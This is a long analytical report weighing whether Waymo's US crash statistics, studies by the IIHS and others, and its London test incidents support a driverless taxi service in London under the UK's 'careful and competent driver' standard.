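| Would choose a driverless taxi at equal cost and convenience | 6% | 9% |

Differences of six or seven points are slightly larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, so Britons were probably somewhat more reluctant than Americans. But most Americans were unwilling too, even though driverless taxis were already running in several US cities.

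YouGov carried out the British poll the day before Waymo announced its London plan and three days before NHTSA opened the school bus evaluation, so the poll can't show whether the US investigations put people off.

Waymo may also find it harder to attract riders than the question about equal cost implies. According to Visavadia, a spokesperson at the London event said fares would be "competitive" but "premium" and would rise at busy times. Still, if Londoners are like the rest of the country, the 6% who would choose a driverless taxi are several hundred thousand people, enough to keep a small first fleet busy.

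Visavadia also cited a survey in which 73% of drivers said they "wouldn't be comfortable" using a driverless taxi. The article doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size, so this figure is less useful than YouGov's. The survey also covered drivers, who may differ from the people who usually take taxis.

A YouGov survey of Londoners in June 2026, published as the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous passenger vehicles June 2026* (2026), found that 42% opposed the introduction of these vehicles in the city and 29% supported it. Separately, 29% said they were likely to use one. This figure is not directly comparable with the much lower 6% in the national poll because the questions were different. Someone can expect to try a driverless taxi and still prefer a human driver on most trips.

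Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis* reported on a national BMG Research survey of 1,540 people in March 2026. A clear majority wanted the government and regulators to act before companies expand driverless taxi services, whereas Florida's rules let companies expand first.

In the London survey, the Greater London Authority found that the most common worry was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48%), ahead of road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). Waymo's figures on injury crashes are relevant to road danger, but they leave out many problems of the kind that worried the largest group, such as cars stalling during San Francisco's power cut.

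## Whether Waymo's US safety statistics apply to London

Waymo's crash figures come from five American cities and compare its cars with human drivers in those cities. Britain has a much lower rate of road deaths than the United States, and London's streets are laid out and used differently. Even if Waymo's cars drove equally well in both countries, an 82% reduction in injury crashes in America would not necessarily mean an 82% reduction in London.

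### How Waymo calculates its crash reductions

Waymo publishes its figures on a website called Waymo Safety Impact. It works them out in four steps:

1. It counts its driverless crashes from the reports it has to file with NHTSA, including crashes that were someone else's fault. It leaves out those in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked.
2. It divides the count by its driverless miles to get a rate per million miles.
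3. For the human benchmark, it takes police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
4. It adjusts the benchmark to match where in each city its own cars drive, because crowded districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

The reduction is then:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's rate ÷ human benchmark)

Waymo repeats this comparison for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a serious injury or death. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

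The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is fair because the human mileage includes the miles of both cars, whereas Waymo's mileage includes only its own. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo's rate therefore can't be compared directly with British figures for collisions or casualties per mile.

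Some differences remain. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data do not show when people drive, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. None of its five cities gets much snow.

### The results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in the five cities. Its cars were in about 182 injury crashes, 841 fewer than the 1,023 the benchmark predicts.

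| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The overall reduction is based on about 182 crashes and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 85%, which accounts for chance but not for any error in the benchmark. Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark, but the interval is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%, because there were only about three such crashes against an expected 58. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians and 86% lower for cyclists.

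The overall injury figure has been very stable. Waymo also reported 82% at 170 million miles and again at 220 million, in the first update to include Atlanta (Waymo, 2026). At the time of the London event in January, the latest published data covered 127 million miles to September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

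Waymo also describes its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", a claim quoted in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The claim fits the figures for serious injuries and for pedestrians, but for all injury crashes the human rate is between five and six times Waymo's.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. That category accounts for nearly half of all injury crashes avoided. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions was only 48%, with 88 crashes against an expected 169.

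### The argument for London

To get from these results to a forecast for London, one has to accept three premises:

1. Waymo's cars really do have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the United States.
2. The reduction holds from one city to another.
3. London does not differ from those cities in any way that would change it.

Waymo assesses whether new software is safe enough to run without a driver before releasing it, then uses crash data to check that assessment process. Its own argument is more cautious, saying that good results build confidence that the process will "yield similar safety impact results" in new areas. By this argument, Londoners would have to trust Waymo's testing as well as its statistics.

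Suzy Charman runs the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity. After Waymo hosted her on a ride in Atlanta, she made much the same argument as Greenwood. A car that is never drunk or distracted should help in London too, but we can't infer from this how often it would make its own mistakes on unfamiliar streets.

### Whether the American reduction is real

The best outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This deals with the problem that Waymo must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore.

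The analysis was limited to 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%), almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the two methods are quite different.

The study is a preprint that depends on the researchers' judgement about what people would report and on mileage supplied by Waymo, the only operator with suitable published figures. Teoh and Kidd had also previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. None of this seems likely to explain a gap this large. Waymo said the study validated its own earlier analysis, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

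That earlier analysis is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and other Waymo researchers covering 56.7 million miles. They found 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also found statistically significant reductions in crashes that injured pedestrians and in crashes that injured cyclists.

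*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used an AI model to sort federal reports from all operators by crash type, then compared them with a national sample of human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of the automated cars' crashes than of the human crashes. This is consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the comparison cannot show how often the automated cars crash.

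Insurance claims are another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars in new areas, describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, which suggests that Waymo's advantage isn't mainly due to newer cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not independent.

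A stronger objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimated that differences in occupancy explained about 42% of the apparent gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often crashes caused injuries. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not its car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused injuries. That is a good answer, although empty seats may still account for part of the reduction in injuries.

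The first premise is therefore well supported for injury crashes on ordinary streets. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars were safer "on a limited scale" but that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Whether the reduction holds across cities

Waymo reports reductions in all five cities, ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. This is encouraging for London, since the company has moved its system to new cities several times and kept most of the benefit. But Waymo had also opened in other cities by then, and newer ones such as Miami did not yet have enough miles to be included.

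Teoh and colleagues found more variation between cities. Waymo's rate of all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that result means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes.

San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's analysis but the smallest among the three larger cities in the IIHS study. This is partly because Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a reduction of about 75%, based on only five Waymo crashes.

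The rest of the difference comes largely from the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers use 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its figure to about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer comparison for its cars. In London, a citywide benchmark could likewise produce a very different result from one for a few central boroughs, even if the cars drove the same way.

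Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little between US cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The percentage reduction is therefore smallest in Los Angeles and Phoenix, where the human benchmark is lowest. If London's human rate is also low, the reduction there could be smaller than 82% even if Waymo drives as well as it does in the US.

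### How London differs

The US road death rate has been about 11 to 14 per billion miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The British rate is about 5 per billion. These are national rates, and injury crash rates in London and American cities might compare differently. Even so, it is risky to assume that the human crash rate Waymo is measured against would be as high in London as in the US.

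London traffic drives on the left, whereas all five cities in Waymo's data drive on the right. In London, the difficult turn across oncoming traffic is to the right, and vehicles approach junctions from the opposite side. Waymo's software has to predict what other road users will do, and Waymo has developed those predictions mostly in right-hand traffic. Because nearly half of the injury crashes avoided in America were at intersections, mistakes at London junctions could remove a large part of the safety benefit.

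Waymo has begun work in other places where people drive on the left. It planned human-driven data collection in Tokyo in April 2025, according to a Reuters report listed in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), and has since announced plans for Singapore. The published crash comparison includes no driverless miles from either city.

*Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) quotes McNamara, of the black cab drivers' association, as saying that it is "virtually impossible to drive anywhere" in London without someone walking in front of you. People in Britain may generally cross wherever they like, while many American places restrict crossing between junctions. This legal difference doesn't directly affect Waymo's statistics, because Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault. If people cross more often in London, that would probably raise the crash rate for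 human drivers as well as for Waymo.

Waymo has a good safety record with pedestrians in the US, with seven injury crashes against a benchmark of 93. Its cars also encounter people there who cross mid-block, as the girl in Santa Monica did. It is unclear whether the cars can interpret the behaviour of London pedestrians, who may step out expecting a driver to slow down.

Drivers must give way to anyone already on a zebra crossing, usually with no traffic light. American cities also have crosswalks without lights, so the basic task is not new to Waymo. But the road markings and flashing yellow beacons are different, and the car has to predict whether someone at the kerb is about to cross. A car that waits for everyone near the kerb might be safe but block the road.

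The IIHS study had too few cyclist crashes to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers around cyclists. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 1.19 times the human rate, but with only three crashes, the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, which is consistent with Waymo being much safer or much more dangerous. Waymo's later figures are more informative. It had nine crashes that injured cyclists, against an expected 65, a reduction of 86% (interval roughly 74% to 94%). London might have much denser cycle traffic than the streets where those crashes were counted, with riders passing on both sides of a queue.

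McNamara contrasted London's tangled road network with the grids of San Francisco and Phoenix. An unusual layout is less of a problem for a car with a detailed map than for a driver who has to memorise it. Negotiating with other people is harder, for example when parked cars leave room for only one vehicle and two drivers have to decide who goes first. If a Waymo car stops and waits there, it can cause a long queue without crashing.

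In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's US driving has been closer to London speeds than the average American's. But human drivers cause fewer serious injuries at low speeds, so there are fewer for Waymo to prevent.

Because of these differences, the American crash data do not directly support the third premise, and the size of the benefit is uncertain even if Waymo keeps an advantage. The differences do not show that Waymo would do badly in London.

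### Illustration 1: a lower human crash rate in London

On a scale where human drivers in the American cities have a crash rate of 100, Waymo's rate is 18. The table compares a human rate of 50 in London with Waymo's rate, first unchanged and then doubled. All the London rates are assumptions.

| Case | Human rate | Waymo's rate | Reduction | Crashes avoided over the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
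| American cities | 100 | 18 | 82% | 82 |
| London, Waymo's rate unchanged | 50 | 18 | 64% | 32 |
| London, Waymo's rate doubled | 50 | 36 | 28% | 14 |

A human rate of 50 is within the American range, since the rate in Phoenix is about 52 on the same scale. Waymo's rate there is about 15, which gives the 71% reduction in the city table. The second row is therefore close to what Waymo has already achieved.

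A doubling of Waymo's rate would be outside its American experience, since its highest city rate, in Los Angeles, is about 1.3 times its average. But moving to London is a bigger change than moving from Phoenix to Los Angeles, so London's rate could exceed the American range. Waymo's rate would have to rise to nearly 2.8 times its American level to match a human rate of 50.

The percentage reduction alone can mislead. Between the first row and the second, it falls by less than a quarter, but the number of crashes avoided, shown in the last column, falls by more than half. Waymo could still achieve a respectable percentage reduction in London while preventing far fewer injuries per mile than it does in America.

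### Illustration 2: the miles needed to compare deaths

Deaths are too rare to compare quickly. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for events that have not happened yet. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below 3 ÷ *n* per mile. The rule uses 3 because when three deaths are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.

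British roads have about 5 deaths per billion vehicle miles. To show that its rate is no worse, Waymo would need:

3 ÷ (5 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 600 million miles without a death

The rate of five deaths per billion miles is rounded up. The Department for Transport counted about 1,600 deaths in Great Britain in 2024, or roughly 4.8 per billion miles, which raises the required mileage to about 625 million miles. A single death would raise it to nearly a billion, even if Waymo's car was not at fault. The calculation also assumes that London has the national death rate, which includes deaths on motorways and country roads.

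In early 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in the US with about 3,000 cars. At the same mileage per car, a London fleet of 300 would take about 29 years to drive 600 million miles. Londoners will therefore have to decide whether to accept the service before there is enough London data to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

Waymo has not driven enough miles in the US for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it counts them in its serious-injury category and does not report them separately. The IIHS sample included no deaths, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash over the same distance.

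Counting injury crashes would provide an answer much sooner. The London cases in the first illustration use a human rate of about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles. If the crash counts came out as expected, Waymo would need about 5 million miles to distinguish a 64% reduction from no reduction, and about 26 million for a 28% reduction. The same 300 cars would drive 5 million miles in about three months and 26 million in about fifteen. The comparison would require a British benchmark that defines a crash the same way Waymo's data does.

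### What the school bus case adds

The fault behind Waymo's school bus recall may never appear in London, because British drivers have no general duty to stop for a school bus.

Britain does have a similar rule for school crossing patrols, the "lollipop" men and women who help children across the road. When a patrol holds up the stop sign, drivers must stop and stay stopped until the sign comes down. A car that stopped but set off too early would repeat what Waymo's cars did in Austin. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars have this problem, but it would be an obvious thing to test.

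Waymo's slowness in fixing faults is more likely to carry over to London, because it concerns how the company works rather than an American traffic law. Its cars kept illegally passing school buses after Waymo had updated the whole fleet and said the problem was much improved. If a comparable fault appeared in London, Waymo's assurance that new software had fixed it would not be sufficient evidence.

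Remote assistance agents could also give cars wrong answers in London, as one did in Austin on 12 January. They would need to recognise British signs, crossings and hand signals. Waymo cites an independent audit that found its remote assistance programme followed industry best practice. The audit is useful, but it does not give an error rate, and Waymo has not published one.

Because none of the Austin violations caused a collision, Waymo's crash statistics gave no warning of any of this.

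Koopman's doubt about relying on miles driven with older software also applies to the 82% figure. Waymo combines results from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It says it assesses each new version separately before release, but that assessment did not catch the school bus fault. Waymo's London cars would use software that is adapted for British roads and newer than most of the versions included in the 82% figure.

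### What the critics say, and Waymo's replies

Jim Densham, policy manager at the campaigning charity Cycling UK, accepted in *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* that automated cars are always alert and do not break the speed limit. But he called the research on pedestrians and cyclists limited, and wanted more independent studies and proof of safety "in each location" before the cars are allowed onto streets where people walk and cycle. The IIHS study has since provided independent evidence, but very little of it concerns cyclists and none comes from London.

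Densham also wrote that "there must be no mistakes, from day one". No driver could meet that standard. Even at Waymo's American rate, 300 cars in London would together be in about one injury crash a month, though they would not always be at fault. Waymo responds to calls for perfection by arguing that waiting also does harm, and it cites RAND Corporation modelling in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This argument holds only if the cars are already safer than London's drivers, which Densham wants Waymo to prove.

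His request for local proof is easier to defend. He argues that careful drivers do more than follow the rules. They slow down near a school, for example, or are ready to stop for someone without right of way. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and as Teoh and colleagues point out, having fewer crashes than the average human does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo says it uses its crash comparison to measure its effect on current traffic, and a separate assessment to decide whether the cars are safe enough to release.

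McNamara's members could lose work to Waymo, but his question about how the cars will cope with so many pedestrians is fair. In Chan's article, Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher addressed competition instead, saying that Waymo wanted to add another option, not replace anyone. Waymo's website has a more relevant answer. It says that the company's cars drive so much that they regularly meet hard situations, such as pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars, and that their crash rate would be far higher if they could not handle them. This is convincing for the cities where Waymo has measured that rate.

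Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, has questioned the idea that a self-driving car is a self-contained driver. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (2021), which he wrote with Tennant, draws on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others to describe how the cars depend on their surroundings, including infrastructure and the behaviour of other road users. If so, Waymo's American results depend partly on American cities and could change elsewhere. Waymo can answer that it has moved between cities with different layouts and kept its crash rate low. That is good evidence against a strong version of the objection, but all those cities share American road rules and habits.

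David Zipper, a transport writer and senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, has argued that robotaxis could add to traffic, and that cities already have proven ways to make streets safer, such as better public transport and street design. Waymo replies that society can pursue both these measures and automated cars. It also says its service would cause a net rise in crashes only if it increased total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic.

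That calculation leaves out what the Waymo trips replace. A Waymo trip removes some human driving if the passenger would otherwise have driven or taken a cab, but it adds a car to the road if they would have taken the Tube. The number of crashes falls only if the share of Waymo's miles that replaces human driving exceeds Waymo's crash rate divided by the human one. With the American rates, the share has to exceed 18%, which seems easy to achieve. In the two London cases from the first illustration, it has to exceed 36% or 72%. Miles driven empty between passengers make the required share harder to reach, as do passengers who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

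## What Waymo's test driving in London has shown

Waymo began driving in London in late 2025, but its tests there provide only limited evidence to compare with the American record because they have had a person in the driver's seat. Waymo says the person in the driver's seat was driving in the two most serious incidents reported in the press, a collision with a motorcycle and a breach of a police cordon.

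### From manual driving to self-driving

On 8 December 2025 Waymo posted that its vehicles were "now driving in London", according to LBC's *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch*. People drove them manually at this stage. Waymo's list of test areas, in Ealing.News' *Waymo to trial self-driving cars in Ealing and across London*, includes 19 boroughs, from Ealing in the west to Barking and Dagenham in the east, plus the City of London. The company said testing typically ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The cars' depot is at Park Royal in Brent, and Waymo had named Moove as its fleet operations partner.

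On 14 April 2026, Waymo's *Autonomous driving in London* announced that the software had started driving, with "trained specialists behind the wheel". The company had already tested it on a closed course. Just Auto's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* also dates the start of manual driving to December, so the manual stage lasted about four months.

The fleet grew from about 24 cars in January to about 100 by April. The cars covered 100 square miles, roughly a sixth of Greater London, according to *London gets closer to its first robotaxi service as Waymo begins testing*. Waymo's staff still drove manually at times after the software took over, and someone watching from the pavement can't tell whether the software or a person is driving.

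Waymo said it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" manually in London by mid-April. Its American fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about four hours at most. In its April announcement, Waymo did not say how many miles its software had driven in London.

### How Waymo uses the London miles

Waymo said the manually driven miles gave its software a "baseline of context" and let its engineers train it in a simulated London. In a simulation, engineers can run the same junction many times and change what other road users do, without putting anyone at risk. They can also let the software make mistakes that a safety driver would have to prevent on a real street.

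Waymo adds the London recordings to the fleet-wide data it uses to train its AI models, its chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Saskia Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, an interview for City AM. He said the models improve as the data become more diverse. Sirens and emergency lights, for example, differ from city to city, he said, and a flashing light can mean different things in different places. The cars also time their journeys to estimate how much traffic each road can carry.

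Simulating London is a sensible way to prepare, but Waymo's April announcement included no results from the simulation, and all its safety figures came from the US. The simulation is also limited by the data used to build it. Tens of thousands of miles of driving will include plenty of zebra crossings and parked vans, but few of the rare events that cause serious crashes, so engineers have to invent those or adapt them from other cities.

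Panigrahi also said that when a police officer has just arrived at an emergency, a car could check with a remote operator whether this is "an authorised person telling me to break the red light". A Waymo car drove past a school bus in Austin on 12 January because it received a wrong answer to a similar question. Waymo said it was working with London's emergency services months before any launch, which should help its agents recognise British uniforms and signals but would not rule out a mistaken answer.

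### The collision on the Old Kent Road

Late on Saturday 27 June 2026, a Waymo Jaguar queuing on the Old Kent Road in south London pulled out to turn right into Marcia Street and collided with a motorcycle coming the other way. The fullest account is in *Odds and Ends of History*, the newsletter of the writer James O'Malley (2026), who contacted Waymo after seeing a photograph of the scene.

Waymo told O'Malley that an "autonomous specialist" was driving the car manually and that the collision happened at low speed. The motorcyclist could stand and walk immediately afterwards and declined to travel by ambulance. This suggests that any injuries were minor, but Waymo did not say whether the rider was hurt. It said it was cooperating with local authorities. O'Malley quotes neither the police nor the motorcyclist, so the public account comes almost entirely from Waymo.

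O'Malley adds that, as he understands it, the software had been driving along the Old Kent Road. When the car stopped in traffic, the safety driver switched the software off, took full control and pulled out. He doesn't name his source for this.

If he is right, a person made the mistake, but neither Waymo's statement nor O'Malley's article gives the driver's reason for taking over. If the car was stuck, or failed to leave the queue when it needed to, the driver was making up for a weakness in the software. If the driver just preferred to make the turn, the crash has no bearing on the software. Waymo may be able to find out the reason from the car's logs and by asking the driver.

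Takeovers have preceded other Waymo crashes. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes one in Mountain View, California, where a test driver took control because another car was moving towards the Waymo's lane. The driver steered right and hit a motorcyclist who had just moved into that lane to pass. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* describes another in New Orleans in September 2026, where a test driver took over from the software on a narrow street with debris along both kerbs, then hit a traffic cone and a fire hydrant. Three cases from eight years of testing are too few to show that takeovers are especially dangerous, but the software can contribute to a crash that happens in "manual mode".

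### What people made of the photograph

Gautam Kambhampati had posted the photograph on Bluesky. According to O'Malley, many people who replied took it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous and do not belong on British streets. The photograph could show that a Waymo and a motorcycle had collided, but not who was driving, who was at fault or how often such collisions happen.

Some people still doubted Waymo after O'Malley posted the company's statement. Waymo had an interest in blaming a person, and its phrase "autonomous specialist" could easily sound as if the car had been driving itself. However, a false statement would have been a serious risk while the authorities were reviewing the crash and Waymo was seeking permission to operate.

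O'Malley's correction is therefore probably right, but he goes too far in arguing that the crash is really evidence of the danger of human driving. A single collision is no better evidence against human drivers than it would have been against the software. This driver was also switching between supervising a machine and driving, which ordinary motorists don't do.

He also writes that "nobody is dying or getting hurt" where robotaxis operate in American and Chinese cities, and that any deaths or injuries would have been in the news. Waymo's own injury data and the Santa Monica collision show that this is wrong. He could have made a better argument from the same data by comparing Waymo's injury rate with that of human drivers.

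O'Malley accepts that the cars are unproven in London. He doubts this is much of a problem, because downtown San Francisco is also dense and full of pedestrians and bikes, and because the British company Wayve has shown that software can drive in London. Waymo's San Francisco results support him, since its estimated reduction in injury crashes is largest there. Wayve's driving is weaker support, because Wayve has its own system and its performance doesn't show how safely Waymo's would drive in London.

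### The police cordon in Harlesden

In April 2026 a Waymo car drove through a police cordon on Harlesden High Street in north-west London, where officers were investigating a double stabbing. Waymo said a driver had full manual control of the car and had since been suspended, according to Highways News' *Trial and error* (2026).

The local Green Party started a petition asking the Mayor of London to suspend the trial, and claimed that the vehicles "do not meet the minimum safety standards". If Waymo's account is correct, the incident is not evidence about how the software drives. It is still a reason to ask how Waymo and its operations partner choose and train their drivers, who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The party's other objections, to the lack of public consultation, possible congestion and the loss of driving jobs, do not depend on who drove through the cordon.

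Waymo told LBC that in automated mode the car would have identified the danger and stopped. That may be true, but Waymo's American record gives some reason to doubt it. LBC pointed out that a driverless Waymo had entered a crime scene in Atlanta in February, after someone shot two police officers there. Another had carried a passenger through a police standoff in Los Angeles in December 2025. Seven months after the Harlesden incident, Waymo issued a recall in the US over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand.

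### The dead end in Spitalfields

From the start of May, Waymo cars kept driving into Elder Street, a cul-de-sac in Spitalfields, east London, in the early hours and reversing out. The BBC's *Lost Waymo test car keeps waking us up* quotes a resident, Chris Lloyd, who recognised the Waymo by its reversing noise. Highways News described footage of a car mounting the kerb at 4:15 a.m. as it struggled to turn round. Residents said this had happened three times in a week.

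The reports say a safety driver was operating the cars, but by May the software was also driving some of Waymo's London cars, so it is unclear whether a person or the software was driving each time. Routing was the more obvious problem, because Waymo kept sending cars to a street they had trouble leaving. Panigrahi told Saskia Koopman that the cars were collecting data, and that far fewer would go there in a real service because passengers would seldom hail one there. He said Waymo now had enough data and was avoiding the area.

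Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Gopal and Warren report in *Waymo self-driving cars disrupt London cul-de-sac, prompting expanded road blocks* that it initially blocked Elder Street on its system, but cars got in by a connecting road, so it had to block more roads. Lost sleep is a much smaller harm than the risk to children around school buses, but in both cases Waymo's correction did not cover every way the problem could occur, and it learned this from people outside the company.

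### Two cars face to face near Tower Bridge

Phil Farrelly, a black-cab driver, described another incident in a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished in September 2026. About two weeks earlier, he had turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge. He said two autonomous vehicles had met on a one-lane road and were stuck until their safety drivers took over.

Farrelly did not say which company owned the cars. Waymo, Wayve and the Chinese company Baidu were all testing in London at the time, so the incident can't be attributed to Waymo. The account also comes from a single witness, who arrived after the jam had started and whose trade competes with robotaxis.

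It is believable all the same. On a narrow London street, one driver usually has to reverse or pull into a gap, and the two drivers use a flash of the headlights or a wave to settle who will do it. Two automated cars might each wait for the other to move. In a driverless service, neither car would have anyone inside to take the wheel. Remote staff, possibly from two different companies, would have to advise both cars while traffic built up.

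### What testing with a safety driver can show

Supervised driving is a good way to find problems like these. Engineers can check whether the software recognises a zebra crossing, gives way at a roundabout, judges a right turn across traffic and responds to a British siren. When it fails, they can change the software and test it again in the same place. A record of every takeover would also show which streets and manoeuvres cause the most trouble.

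Waymo's test driving in London cannot provide a crash rate for driverless cars, because safety drivers change the number of crashes. They prevent some that the software would have had alone and can cause others that it would have avoided, as may have happened on the Old Kent Road. Waymo can simulate what its car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over, but the result depends on how realistically the simulation represents everyone else on the road.

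Even without this problem, the known London mileage is too small for a record free of injury crashes to be strong evidence that Waymo's software is safer than an average driver. At the human rate assumed for London in the earlier illustration, 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would have about an 83% chance of covering 100,000 miles without one.

The public also has much less information about the London tests than about Waymo's American service.

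| Information | United States | London |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in five cities | "Tens of thousands" of manual miles by April 2026; no figure for self-driving in the April announcement |
| Crashes | Waymo's counts and reports to NHTSA | Waymo's replies to reporters about individual incidents |
| Who was driving | Stated in the federal report, as in New Orleans | Known for Harlesden and the Old Kent Road because Waymo told reporters |
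| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Published for driverless cars | None, since there is no driverless service to measure |

Waymo had to file a report on its New Orleans collision even though the test driver was in control at impact. The report describes the street, the takeover and what the car hit. Londoners have no similar report on the Old Kent Road collision, which would have answered most of the questions people were arguing about on Bluesky. Waymo could publish one voluntarily, along with its London mileage and the number of takeovers.

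### The service in December 2026

Waymo had not opened its London service by early December 2026. It had applied for a UK licence by late August, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (2026), and was still testing without passengers in early September. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported on 15 September that no operator had permission to sell driverless rides in London. Analysts cited by The Irish Times thought regulators might not authorise a wider rollout of robotaxis there until 2027 or 2028.

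Panigrahi said Waymo would begin in an area smaller than its test area, "with a few cars", and expand slowly. That would limit the harm from any early fault but delay evidence about safety. Driving the 5 million miles that could confirm a 64% reduction in injury crashes would take 30 cars almost two and a half years, compared with three months for the 300 cars assumed earlier.

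## How British approval treats evidence from the United States

Waymo opened in Miami without applying for a permit, but in London it needs approval from British officials before it can carry passengers without a driver. That gives the officials a chance to examine its American record first. British law does not explicitly require them to, and Waymo's published crash statistics do not measure whether it meets the standard the law sets.

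### The "careful and competent" driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May that year, contains a "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if its makers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to step in if needed. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

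Officials have to apply the test to the places and conditions where the vehicle will run, and a vehicle can pass in one place and fail in another. American results can serve as evidence about London, but they can't replace an assessment of the vehicle for London's streets.

The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably safe" to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary writes and both Houses of Parliament must approve. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

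A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who have the skills but are not always careful, and people who are distracted, drunk or otherwise impaired. The government explained this in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the draft principles, which opened on 17 June. Lewis (2026) had noted the same distinction in January in *Driverless cars in London*, a paper for the London Assembly. Waymo's human benchmark also includes careless and impaired drivers, so an 82% reduction against it does not by itself show that Waymo meets the British standard.

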